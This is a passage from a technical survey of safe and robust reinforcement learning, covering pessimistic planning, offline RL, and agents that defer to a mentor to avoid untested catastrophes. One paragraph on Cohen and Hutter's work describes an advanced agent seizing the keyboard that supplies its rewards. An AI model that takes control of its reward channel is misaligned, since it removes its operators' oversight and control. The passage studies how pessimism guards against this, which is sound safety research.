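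However, these increases multiply over many steps. Suppose an episode begins with 60 tosses of a fair coin. The first head takes the agent to a safe state, where it collects a reward of 1 at the end. If all 60 tosses are tails, the agent reaches a broken machine with the same two buttons as before, and it collects the reward only if it repairs the machine. A chi-square ball of radius 1 around a fair coin contains a coin that always lands tails, so under the worst kernel the agent reaches the machine every time. The right button then repairs it with probability 0.6 in the worst case, and the wrong one never does. An agent that has never seen the machine cannot know which button is right, so it must lose at least 0.3 per episode in one of the two cases.

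In training, the agent reaches the machine about once in $10^{18}$ episodes, but for a loss of 0.1, the chi-square formula in the table gives only 370 billion episodes. The gap between these numbers grows exponentially with longer runs of tosses, so the bound can't hold here unless its constant depends on the problem. This agrees with He and colleagues' lower bound, which also covers chi-square sets. The example has a worthless state, the machine that stays broken, but this doesn't help because nature can't send the agent there straight from a coin toss, since that never happens in training.

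Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on Frozen Lake and on a problem in which a gambler bets on coin flips until he reaches a target or runs out of money. Averaged over ten runs, it had lower robust regret than both ORBIT and an ordinary learning algorithm, and it needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. But neither problem tests whether the algorithm can learn to recover from a failure it rarely encounters, because an agent that falls into a hole can't climb out and a gambler without money can't bet.

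Other researchers have extended these methods to problems with too many states to list. Liu and Xu's work with fail states already describes the transitions through a limited number of features. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) allows more general descriptions. When values are linear in $d$ features, its regret bound for total variation sets is of order $H^2 d \min\{H, 1/\rho\}\sqrt{K}$, which doesn't depend on the number of states. Features let the agent apply what it learns in one state to others, so it doesn't have to visit every state. For a broken machine that never appears in training, this helps only if the features connect its buttons to something the agent has already tried.

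## Treating untested actions as dangerous

Unlike the agents in the previous section, an operator who has only a logbook of past runs can't practise, and some actions may be rare in the logbook or missing from it. He can still plan by assuming the worst about those actions. He did this earlier when he allowed all distributions for running the machine fast, which was untested. Fast running was then worth only 1, so he ran the machine slow even though no one had seen a breakdown.

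The same caution protects the planner from settings that look safe by luck. Suppose the machine has 100 other settings, each of which earns 1 per step and has an even chance of breaking the machine at every step. The logbook records one step at each setting, so about 50 of them have no recorded breakdown. A planner who trusts the observed frequencies estimates the risk of those 50 as zero and picks one, expecting a total of 20 but earning 1.90 on average. One step without a breakdown rules out only risks above 0.95 at the 95% confidence level. The worst-case value of such a setting is therefore 1.05, so a pessimistic planner keeps the machine on the slow setting.

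### Competing with the policies in the data

A pessimistic plan can't be much worse than any policy that the data cover well. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a valid uncertainty set and $\pi_R$ the policy with the highest robust value. The argument that earlier compared $\pi_R$ with the best policy works for any policy $\pi$, so $\pi_R$ loses to $\pi$ by at most $V^{\pi}_P - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{U}}$. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the radius of the set at each pair, in L1 distance. Adding up the possible errors along the path that $\pi$ really follows gives

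$$V^{\pi}_P - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{U}} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, \rho(s,a),$$

where $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is again the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends at the pair.

This bound has an average over the pairs that $\pi$ uses, where the simulation lemma had a maximum over all pairs. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the factor in front of the average is 380. With an L1 radius of 0.01 for slow running, the operator's plan is at most 3.8 worse than always running slow. His radius for fast running is 2, the largest possible, but it doesn't enter the average because the slow policy never runs fast. A bound based on the largest radius would be 760, although no policy can lose more than 20.

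Offline reinforcement learning is learning from a fixed dataset. Its early theory required full coverage, meaning data on every state-action pair. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) recounts how a series of papers, including two from 2021 by Rashidinejad and co-authors and by Jin, Yang and Wang, replaced this requirement with partial coverage, which requires data on only the pairs that the optimal policy visits.

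A coefficient measures how well the data cover a policy. If $\mu^b(s,a)$ is the share of the data at each pair, a common version is

$$C^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu^b(s,a)}.$$

It is 1 if the data come from $\pi$ itself and infinite if $\pi$ uses a pair that the data lack. The squares come from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which gives

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \mu^b(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)^2}.$$

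The second square root is the typical error on the data's own distribution, and more data reduces this error. The number of records needed therefore grows in proportion to $C^{\pi}$.

Suppose the logbook comes from operators who ran the machine fast 1% of the time, at a risk of 0.05. The coefficient is 1.02 for always running slow and about 52 for always running fast, so the operator needs around 50 times as much data to compete with the fast policy as with the slow one. If the earlier operators never ran it fast, he can't compete with the fast policy at all, which the theory doesn't require.

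### When the environment may also change

Partial coverage settles the matter only if the machine on the factory floor behaves like the one in the logbook. Blanchet and colleagues drop this assumption. Their planner is unsure of the training kernel because the data are limited, and unsure of the deployment kernel because the environment may have changed. It guards against both, which they call double pessimism:

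1. Estimate the training kernel by maximum likelihood. With a table of states, this means using the observed frequencies.
2. Keep every kernel that is close to the estimate, measured by the squared L1 distance averaged over the recorded steps.
3. Around each of these kernels, put a set of the deployment kernels it might turn into.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value under the worst deployment kernel of the worst training kernel.

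A pair that never occurs in the records adds nothing to the average in step 2. If the model is a table, the planner therefore accepts every distribution for that pair, just as the operator does for fast running, and nobody has to mark the pair as untested.

For total variation sets and a table of states, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value given on the order of $C H^4 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$ recorded episodes, ignoring logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 160 billion times $C$. However, the method isn't tuned for tables, and it also covers problems with infinitely many states if kernel functions or a neural network can describe the transitions.

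The $C$ in this formula is a robust version of the coverage coefficient, which compares the data with the visits of the best robust policy under every kernel in the deployment set and takes the worst result. Blanchet and colleagues do this separately for each step of an episode, but the machine example uses discounting, which makes it simpler. Suppose the deployment kernel may differ from the training kernel by 0.01 in total variation. Slow running is still the best robust policy, but under the worst kernel a slow machine can now break with probability 0.01 per step, so it is Broken for 16% of the discounted time. In the logbook with 1% fast running, the machine is Broken for 0.9% of the time. The coefficient rises from 1.02 to 3.4.

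A more careful record gives a worse result. If the earlier operators only ever ran the machine slow, the ordinary coefficient for slow running is exactly 1, but the robust one is infinite, because the worst kernel leads to Broken and the logbook doesn't contain it. Here the theorem does require observations of failure, as Cohen and Hutter said. Support shift causes the same difficulty in online learning, and the same knowledge resolves it, because an operator who knows that Broken is permanent and worth nothing doesn't need data from it. With a Kullback-Leibler set the robust coefficient would stay at 1, but only because such a set excludes failures that the record doesn't contain.

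### One state for everything unknown

When there are too many states for a table, a planner needs another way to recognise untested actions. MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) trains several neural networks on the same data to predict the next state. It treats a state-action pair as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. It then builds a planning model in which every unknown pair leads to an extra absorbing state with a low reward, and looks for the best policy in that model.

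If the extra state earns 0 and fast running is unknown, fast running is worth 1, the same as with the set of all distributions. The extra state can also be worse than any state in the data, so it can represent failures that nobody has listed. Earlier, a state called "anything else" did this for the operator, but slow running could lead to it too. In MOReL, only unknown state-action pairs lead to the extra state. E3, an exploration algorithm from 2002, also combines everything unknown into one extra state, but its agent tries to reach that state.

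This protection depends on how well the test identifies what is unknown. Networks trained only on slow running without breakdowns may all predict that fast running is safe too. Because their predictions agree, the planner then treats fast running as known.

### Keeping to a baseline

Operators often already have a policy that works, and their employers will accept a new one only if it does at least as well. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) calls a new policy that meets this condition safe. An obvious test, adopting the new policy if its worst case beats the old one's best case, can reject clear improvements. In one of the paper's examples, a first decision earns either 0 or 1, and an uncertain step then earns either +10 or −10, whatever the decision was. The baseline policy takes the 0 and the better policy takes the 1. The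 test keeps the baseline because the better policy earns −9 at worst and the baseline earns +10 at best. But both policies face the same uncertain step, so the better one always earns 1 more.

Petrik and his co-authors therefore compare the two policies under the same kernel. They look for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{P' \in \mathcal{U}} \left( V^{\pi}_{P'} - V^{\pi_B}_{P'} \right),$$

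where $\pi_B$ is the baseline. The baseline itself scores 0, so the solution can't have a negative score, and it is safe if the set is valid. It may have to be random. Suppose one action earns 3 under a first kernel and 1 under a second, another earns 2 under both, and the baseline earns 2 and 1. Each new action improves on the baseline under only one of the kernels, but choosing between them by a coin toss gains half a point under either.

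Solving this problem is NP-hard even with rectangular sets, because nature's choice now affects two policies at once. In practice, Petrik and colleagues treat the transitions under the baseline's actions as exactly known and keep the uncertainty for all other actions. This fixes the baseline's value, so the problem becomes ordinary robust planning. They justify this on the grounds that the data usually come from running the baseline. But the baseline may rarely visit some states, and the method then treats poor estimates there as exact, even though the new policy may visit those states often.

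The exact solution's loss compared with the best policy is bounded by the model's errors at the state-action pairs which the best policy and the baseline visit, weighted by how often they visit them. This loss also can't exceed the baseline's own. The bound for a planner who trusts the model uses the largest error at any state-action pair.

They tested the approximate method on two problems. In the first, a grid represents customers moving through a website, and the data come from random actions. With few samples, a planner who trusted the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. Even then, their method improved considerably on the baseline by changing only the decisions for which the model was fairly accurate. In the second, the planner buys and sells energy using a battery. The problem has 1,000 state-action pairs, but the battery's physics is well understood, so only movements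 between 10 price states are uncertain. Their method did best in most cases, while robust planning without a baseline did about as well as trusting the model. The energy results are averages over only five runs.

SPIBB, a 2019 method by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, uses a simpler rule based on counts. If a state-action pair occurs in the data fewer times than some threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline did. SPIBB optimises only over the other pairs. An operator whose baseline never runs the machine fast will never run it fast. If his baseline runs it fast 1% of the time and the count is below the threshold, he must keep running it fast that often, with whatever risk that carries, even if a pessimist would stop.

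### An agent that doubts its whole model

All these planners attach their doubts to particular states and actions. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead holds beliefs about entire world-models, which give probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ for each model $\nu$ in a countable set and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It also has a set of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how its mentor chooses actions. At each step it does the following:

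1. It takes the most probable world-models in order until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief.
2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of these models. That reward is the pessimistic value, $Y$.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to its beliefs, and calculates $X$, the value of the mentor-model's policy in that world-model.
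4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

Values are on the scale from 0 to 1, so slow running is worth 0.6. Suppose the agent is sure about slow running but has three models of fast running, in which the risk of breakage is 0, 0.05 and 1. It gives these models weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, respectively.

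| $\beta$ | Risks it considers | Worst case for fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 | Fast |
| 0.95 | 0 and 0.05 | 0.51 | Slow |
| 0.99 | 0, 0.05 and 1 | 0.05 | Slow |

An agent that averaged over its beliefs would value fast running at 0.94 and choose it. (Cohen and Hutter also require every reward that the agent really receives to be above zero. Broken would have to earn a little, which barely changes these figures.)

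The three models make the same predictions about slow running, so the agent can't learn about fast running by running the machine slowly, and depends on the mentor for that. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and the agent believes that the mentor would run the machine fast. With probability 0.9 it draws the model without risk, which gives $X = 1$ and $Y = 0.6$, and it then defers if $Z$ is below 0.4. So it defers 18% of the time. After the mentor has taken 11 fast steps without a breakdown, the model without risk has more than 95% of the weight, and the agent starts running the machine fast itself. At $\beta = 0.99995$ this takes 146 steps. If the true risk is 0.05, the machine will probably break before then, while the mentor is in charge.

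### Doing as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the pessimistic policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's policy, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The first claim is proved by contradiction. The agent's beliefs always give some weight to the true world and the mentor's real policy. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep drawing that pair and deferring with at least some minimum probability, so it would keep seeing the consequences of the mentor's behaviour. All the models in its top set would come to predict those consequences correctly, and imitating the mentor would then have a pessimistic value close to its true value. Since the agent maximises pessimistic value, its own policy would have to be about as good as the mentor's, which contradicts the assumption.

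Once the agent's policy is as good as the mentor's, $X$ seldom exceeds $Y$ by much, so the agent seldom defers, though it may never stop entirely. For example, if the probability of deferring at step $t$ were $1/t$, the agent would defer about 14 times in the first million steps and would keep deferring occasionally forever.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. Both outcomes are familiar, so even a pessimistic agent has no reason to keep choosing tails.

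None of these results includes a time bound. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time bounds for environments this general, except on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own behaviour. Traps rule out any general bound on regret.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety result is about an event $E$ that has never happened. Formally, $E$ is a set of histories, each ending with an action, and the event happens when the agent or the mentor takes an action that completes one of them. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause $E$ unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent, or even think of it.

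The proof depends on an imaginary world-model, $\mu_E$. It makes the same predictions as the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and predicts zero reward from then on.

1. The agent's set of models has to contain $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within given limits of time and memory, and by considering only events that a computer can recognise within similar limits.
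2. Let $c_E$ be the ratio of the prior weight of $\mu_E$ to that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, both models predict exactly the same things, so no evidence can change the ratio.
3. The agent's belief in the true model may fall, but it rarely falls far. The probability that it ever drops to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$.
4. If $\mu_E$ has more than $1-\beta$ of the belief, the other models can't cover a fraction $\beta$ without it. It must then be among the models the agent considers.
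5. Any policy that causes $E$ at the next step has a value of 0 under $\mu_E$, so its pessimistic value is 0. Either some other policy has a higher pessimistic value and the agent prefers it, or every policy is at 0 and the agent defers to the mentor.

Together these steps give

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Suppose $c_E$ is 0.1 and the true model starts with a weight of 0.01. For 95% assurance, $1-\beta$ can be at most $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.99995. At that value, the imaginary model stays in the top set as long as the true model's weight is above 0.0005, a twentieth of its starting weight. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls that low is at most one in twenty. The formula gives no assurance for an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.95, though that value may sound cautious.

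The factor $w(\mu)$ starts out tiny, because any one model in a large set has little prior weight. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone for a while at the start, which can raise it. If the true model's weight reaches 0.9, a $\beta$ of 0.9955 is enough. This initial period can't raise $c_E$, because no observation distinguishes $\mu$ from $\mu_E$ before the event. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, and describing the event takes 50 bits. Then $c_E$ is about $10^{-15}$ and $1-\beta$ has to be about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. Designers who can't describe the catastrophe also can't calculate $c_E$, so they have to guess how many bits its description might take.

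The theorem applies directly to running the machine fast. If nobody has ever done this, it counts as an event that no one has caused, and a pessimistic enough agent leaves it to the mentor. A breakdown is harder to handle, because the agent observes it only after acting. Under the imaginary model, an action with a 5% risk of breakdown has a reduced value but not a value of zero, so the agent might take it and then hand over to the mentor once the machine has broken. To rule this out, the designers need to apply the theorem to a different event, such as "taking an action with at least a 1% chance of breaking the machine". The theorem can cover this event too, but a computer may need more time to recognise it, so the set of models has to be larger.

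Cohen and Hutter worry that an advanced artificial agent might seize control of its own rewards. Suppose somebody types in the rewards on a keyboard. The agent might believe either that it earns reward for satisfying its operators or that it earns whatever number somebody types. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from doing so, because under the first model it would displease the operators. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask for more rigour. The Oxford thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* develops the theory of pessimism further, motivated by the same danger.

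### What this much pessimism costs

A pessimist may never learn that an untested action is good. If fast running is safe but the operator never tries it, he won't find out. Cohen and Hutter accept this limitation for their agent, which learns about new actions only from the mentor. The only stronger performance guarantee they know of for general environments is asymptotic optimality, and Cohen and colleagues showed that when failures are permanent, an agent with that guarantee is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

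The agent may also be too cautious to act. The theorem covers every sufficiently simple event without precedent, whether good, bad or trivial. "Somebody takes the thousandth action" is such an event, and every action at step 1,000 causes it. Suppose the true model has half the agent's belief, and the model in which rewards stop at that point has a thousandth of that, or 0.0005. This is ten times the share required to be in the top set at $\beta = 0.99995$. At step 1,000 the agent therefore gives every action a pessimistic value of 0 and has to defer. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value falls to 0 only finitely often, but they don't limit how many times.

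They nevertheless expect the agent to be useful. For a $\beta$ of 0.99, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% likely to be real. Their hesitant answer is "very often", and the agent could exploit these patterns. But the example above needed a $\beta$ of 0.99995, and fewer patterns are that certain. Nobody has shown that one value of $\beta$ can make the agent both safe enough and useful enough.

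Nobody can run the agent in a complex environment either. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by examining every possible future up to a horizon. For an accuracy of 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.95$, the horizon is 90 steps. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $10^{81}$ such futures, which the algorithm has to evaluate under each model. Cohen and Hutter reply that any progress on practical methods of Bayesian reasoning will help their agent too, and that approximations might preserve its safety, but they don't prove that any approximation does.

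All the theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. The paper points out that this assumption would be harmless if the agent considered every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate. But a larger set makes the calculation even harder and leaves less prior weight for the true model, so $\beta$ has to be higher. The finite-state planners rely on a similar assumption, that their uncertainty set is valid.

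The theorem also gives no protection against an event that has already happened. Once somebody has broken a machine by running it fast and the agent has still received a positive reward afterward, the agent can reject the model in which breakage ends all rewards. It then judges further breakdowns by their effect on reward, as any other planner would. A second breakdown is formally a new event, which the theorem covers separately, but its description is longer and it may need a higher $\beta$. The guarantee is therefore strongest for failures that nobody has seen, which Cohen and Hutter said robust planning must observe first.

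Finally, the agent is only as safe as its mentor. In *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, Michael Cohen answers the objection that a system combining an agent with a mentor is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. He grants that if the mentor killed everyone, the combined system would too, but he doesn't count this against the proposal. He also denies that the mentor needs access to "the ground truth of the universe". The theorem supports this denial, since it assumes only that the mentor doesn't cause the event, and a mentor can avoid a disaster by habit without knowing that it is possible. Habit helps less when the agent hands control to the mentor because every available action is new, since the mentor may never have faced that situation either.

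## Learning about failures without causing them

Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, but they did not bound the total number of requests. Kosoy derived such a bound for a simpler setting, in which the environment is an MDP and the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about it.

### Asking a mentor

Each hypothesis pairs a transition kernel with a policy that the mentor might be following. Whichever hypothesis is true, the mentor must meet two conditions:

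- It never takes an action that reduces the best reward obtainable in the long run, as an action leading into a trap does.
- In every state, it has a probability above some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run.

A mentor can meet these conditions without being very good. If no action is dangerous, a mentor that acts at random will do, so the agent can't get low regret just by delegating every decision. Instead, it does the following:

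1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the same state under every hypothesis it still holds. If so, it goes ahead. Otherwise it lets the mentor choose.
3. It updates its beliefs using the next state and any choice the mentor made.
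4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The agent learns that an action is safe when it sees that the mentor is willing to take it. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, equally likely at first. Under the first, running the machine fast is safe and the mentor does so half the time. Under the second, running fast can break the machine and the mentor always runs it slow. When the agent draws the first hypothesis, it wants to run fast, but under the second the mentor never would, so the agent delegates to the mentor. If the mentor runs the machine fast, the agent rules out the second hypothesis before anyone sees whether the machine survives. If the mentor chooses slow seven times in a row, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to 1 in 129. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent discards that hypothesis and runs slow from then on. If the first hypothesis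 is true, there is a 1 in 128 chance that the mentor chooses slow all seven times and the agent wrongly discards it. The agent then loses 0.4 per step but keeps its machine.

Each delegation gives the agent at least a minimum amount of information, and with $N$ hypotheses it has only $\ln N$ to learn, so it delegates on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times on average. With the best choice of $\eta$, the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and regret grows as the horizon's three-quarters power. Ignoring constant factors, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives 10 delegations and a regret of 1,000. A horizon of 100 million steps gives 100 delegations and a regret of one million, or 1% of the largest possible reward.

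The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horizon must exceed 300 billion steps before Kosoy's bound limits the loss to a tenth of the largest possible reward, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The bound also holds only if the true kernel and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses.

The condition on traps is strict too. If running the machine slowly carries no risk, a mentor who ever runs it fast violates the condition if doing so has any chance of breaking it, even one in a billion. If running slowly also carried a tiny risk, every machine would eventually break. Its long-run value would be 0 whatever anyone did, so the condition would exclude nothing.

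### Asking only about unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption takes the place of a list of possible environments.

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as a machine's sensor readings, and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so the regret is

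$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues want this total to go to zero as $T$ grows. The usual standard, an average loss per round that goes to zero, is too weak here. An agent that adds a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in each round meets it, but over 10,000 rounds it runs a 1% risk 10,000 times and is practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

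The agent never observes payoffs. All its information comes from the mentor's actions, so its data include no failures and no close calls. To apply what it learns to new inputs, it relies on the condition

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

which limits how much worse it can be to use the mentor's action for $x'$ when the input is $x$.

This condition alone is not enough. If the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is correct, and learning which one doesn't help the agent in the next section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and becomes riskier towards the middle,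 as fast as $L$ allows.

For example, with 10,000 sections, a million rounds and $L = 1$, the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times knows the answer in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

It helps to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. One measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible policies can divide between two actions in every possible way. If the mentor runs the machine fast below some temperature and slow above it, the VC dimension is 1, because no such policy runs the machine fast at the hotter of two temperatures and slow at the cooler one. For policies like these, the theorem also requires that the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated.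 Otherwise an adversary could keep choosing temperatures between those the agent has asked about. An adversary may choose the inputs if the policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

The algorithm keeps a finite set of candidate policies, with a weight for each. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weight of every candidate whose action differs from the mentor's, which limits the number of mistakes. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate according to the weights. It takes that candidate's action only if it has seen the mentor take the same action for a nearby input, and otherwise queries the mentor. This check limits the harm from each mistake.

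If an input consists of $n$ numbers, regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million rounds, these rates give 100,000 requests and a regret of 0.01 with one number, and about 720,000 requests and a regret of 0.52 with ten. With ten numbers, the agent needs $10^{42}$ rounds before it asks in only a tenth of them. Most real machines have more than ten relevant measurements, so the guarantee allows them to ask in nearly every round.

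Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so a decision doesn't count as a mistake merely because it leads the agent into situations the mentor would have avoided. They left open whether regret and the number of requests can both grow more slowly than time for an agent with a single lifetime in an MDP with traps. Plaut's 2025 paper with Liévano-Karim and others studies such environments.

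### Watching is harder than demonstrating

A mentor can watch the agent and step in when something looks dangerous, instead of waiting for a request. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2018 paper by Saunders and co-authors as a recent example of this older idea. They worry that even a mentor who could be trusted never to stumble into a critical failure may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one.

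Suppose the mentor is an experienced operator who always oils the bearings before running the machine fast, out of habit, and doesn't know that a dry machine seizes. If he demonstrates, the agent sees him oil the bearings first. If he only supervises, he may watch the agent start a dry machine and see no reason to stop it. So a demonstration can pass on knowledge that the mentor doesn't know he has. But if the agent's description of the state leaves out the oil, the agent will learn only that the mentor is willing to run the machine fast.

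### Working outwards from safe states

Without a mentor, an agent can still use similarity between states if it can measure how close it is to failure. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin at speed $x$, for example how far the bearings are below their melting point, on some scale. Failure begins where the margin drops below zero. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of speed, then

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - L\,|x'-x|,$$

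so every speed within $g(x)/L$ of a tested one is safe.

Suppose the operator tests speed 1, measures a margin of 0.6, and knows that the slope is at most 2. All speeds within $0.6/2 = 0.3$ of that speed are safe, so he can go up to 1.3. If the margin really falls by 1 per unit, failure begins just above 1.6. At 1.3 he measures 0.3, which lets him go up to 1.45, and there he measures 0.15. Each step halves the remaining distance, so after ten steps he is within 0.0006 of the limit without having caused a failure. But if he had wrongly believed that the slope was at most 0.5, the first test would have seemed to permit speeds up to 2.2, and he could have melted the bearings on the next test.

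The operator also needs a margin he can measure. Bearings get hot before they melt, but some machines run perfectly until they break. For those, he can use the probability of breaking, if he knows how quickly it changes with speed. By the rule of three, 200 fast steps without a breakdown limit the risk at that speed to about 0.015. If the risk rises by at most 0.1 per unit of speed, it stays within the tolerable 0.035 for another 0.2 units. But he still has to test the higher speed, where the risk may be close to 0.035 per step.

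The 2016 method of Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, described in the section on permanent failures, extends a safe region in this way, but it requires known transitions and a safety function defined in advance. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops both requirements when the process has no randomness. It defines a state as safe if the agent is sure it can return from there to a set of states known at the start to be safe.

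The smoothness assumption now applies to the transitions. If the agent has seen action $a'$ lead from $s'$ to $s''$, then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to somewhere within

$$L_s\, d(s,s') + L_a\, d(a,a')$$

of $s''$, where $d$ measures distance and $L_s$ and $L_a$ are known constants. Each observed transition limits the possible outcomes in this way, and the true outcome must satisfy all the limits. The agent takes an action only if every remaining outcome is safe. A new state joins the safe set once some action is certain to lead from it into that set.

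In one of their tests, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, grows muddier on both sides, and traps the robot at 9 and beyond. Suppose the robot knows that jumping 3 units to the left from position 3 takes it to 0. Because $L_s$ is 3 in this test, the same jump from position 4 must land within 3 units of 0, which is firm ground. So the robot knows, before it ever goes to 4, that it can get back.

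In this test, a robot that acted at random soon got stuck. The agents that took only safe actions avoided this, and the one that aimed to reduce its uncertainty about all transitions expanded its safe set most efficiently. In a second test, on hilly ground, none of the methods found the whole safe region within 600 actions. An agent that always tried to directly enlarge its safe set explored one side almost to the limit and then stayed there. After 2,000 actions it had still hardly explored the other side.

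These guarantees don't cover random breakdowns, and they protect only against states the agent can't leave. A collision that damages the robot but lets it drive home counts as safe. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of measurements describing them. Their example of a small drone uses ten measurements, covering orientation, height and velocities. Dividing each into only ten values gives ten billion states.

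### Common causes of different failures

Different state-action pairs can carry the same information even when they are far apart, as when slow running has exactly a tenth of the risk of fast running. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, show how to use such knowledge. They write each transition probability as a known formula in a few unknown parameters. For a rover on Mars that receives its commands through two unreliable satellite channels, the chance that a command gets through is

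$$v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known for each position.

The method first computes a confidence interval for each distinct formula, pooling the data from all transitions that share it. The planner then keeps only the parameter values consistent with every interval. If the intervals all contain their true values with probability $1-\delta$, the remaining set contains the true parameters with at least that probability. The planner can use this set to compute limits on the probability of every transition, including those that never occur in the data.

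An operator can sometimes learn the risk of a failure by testing its causes separately. For example, a machine might break during fast running only if its cooling fan and its cut-out switch fail in the same step. Either can fail alone without harm. If they fail independently, with probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ per step, the risk of breaking in a step is $\theta_1\theta_2$. About 370 tests of each part without a failure put both probabilities below 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the risk of breaking is below 0.0001. The operator would need about 30,000 steps of fast running without a breakdown to show the same thing. He can also let each part fail repeatedly in separate tests, and so estimate the risk precisely without breaking the machine.

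Sharing parameters between rows breaks rectangularity, which makes finding the best robust policy NP-hard. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest possible value of each formula over the remaining parameters and give these intervals to an ordinary robust planner. This makes the plan somewhat more pessimistic but keeps the guarantee. The table shows each method's 99.9% confidence range for the value of the best policy after 100,000 simulated runs. The comparison method pools data for identical formulas but doesn't otherwise use the parameters.

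| Problem | Quantity | Pooling only | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Probability of reaching the goal without a crash | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Mars rover | Probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game | Expected reward | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, the extra calculation raised computing time from 92 to 115 seconds. In another betting problem with about 185,000 distinct formulas, it didn't finish within two hours.

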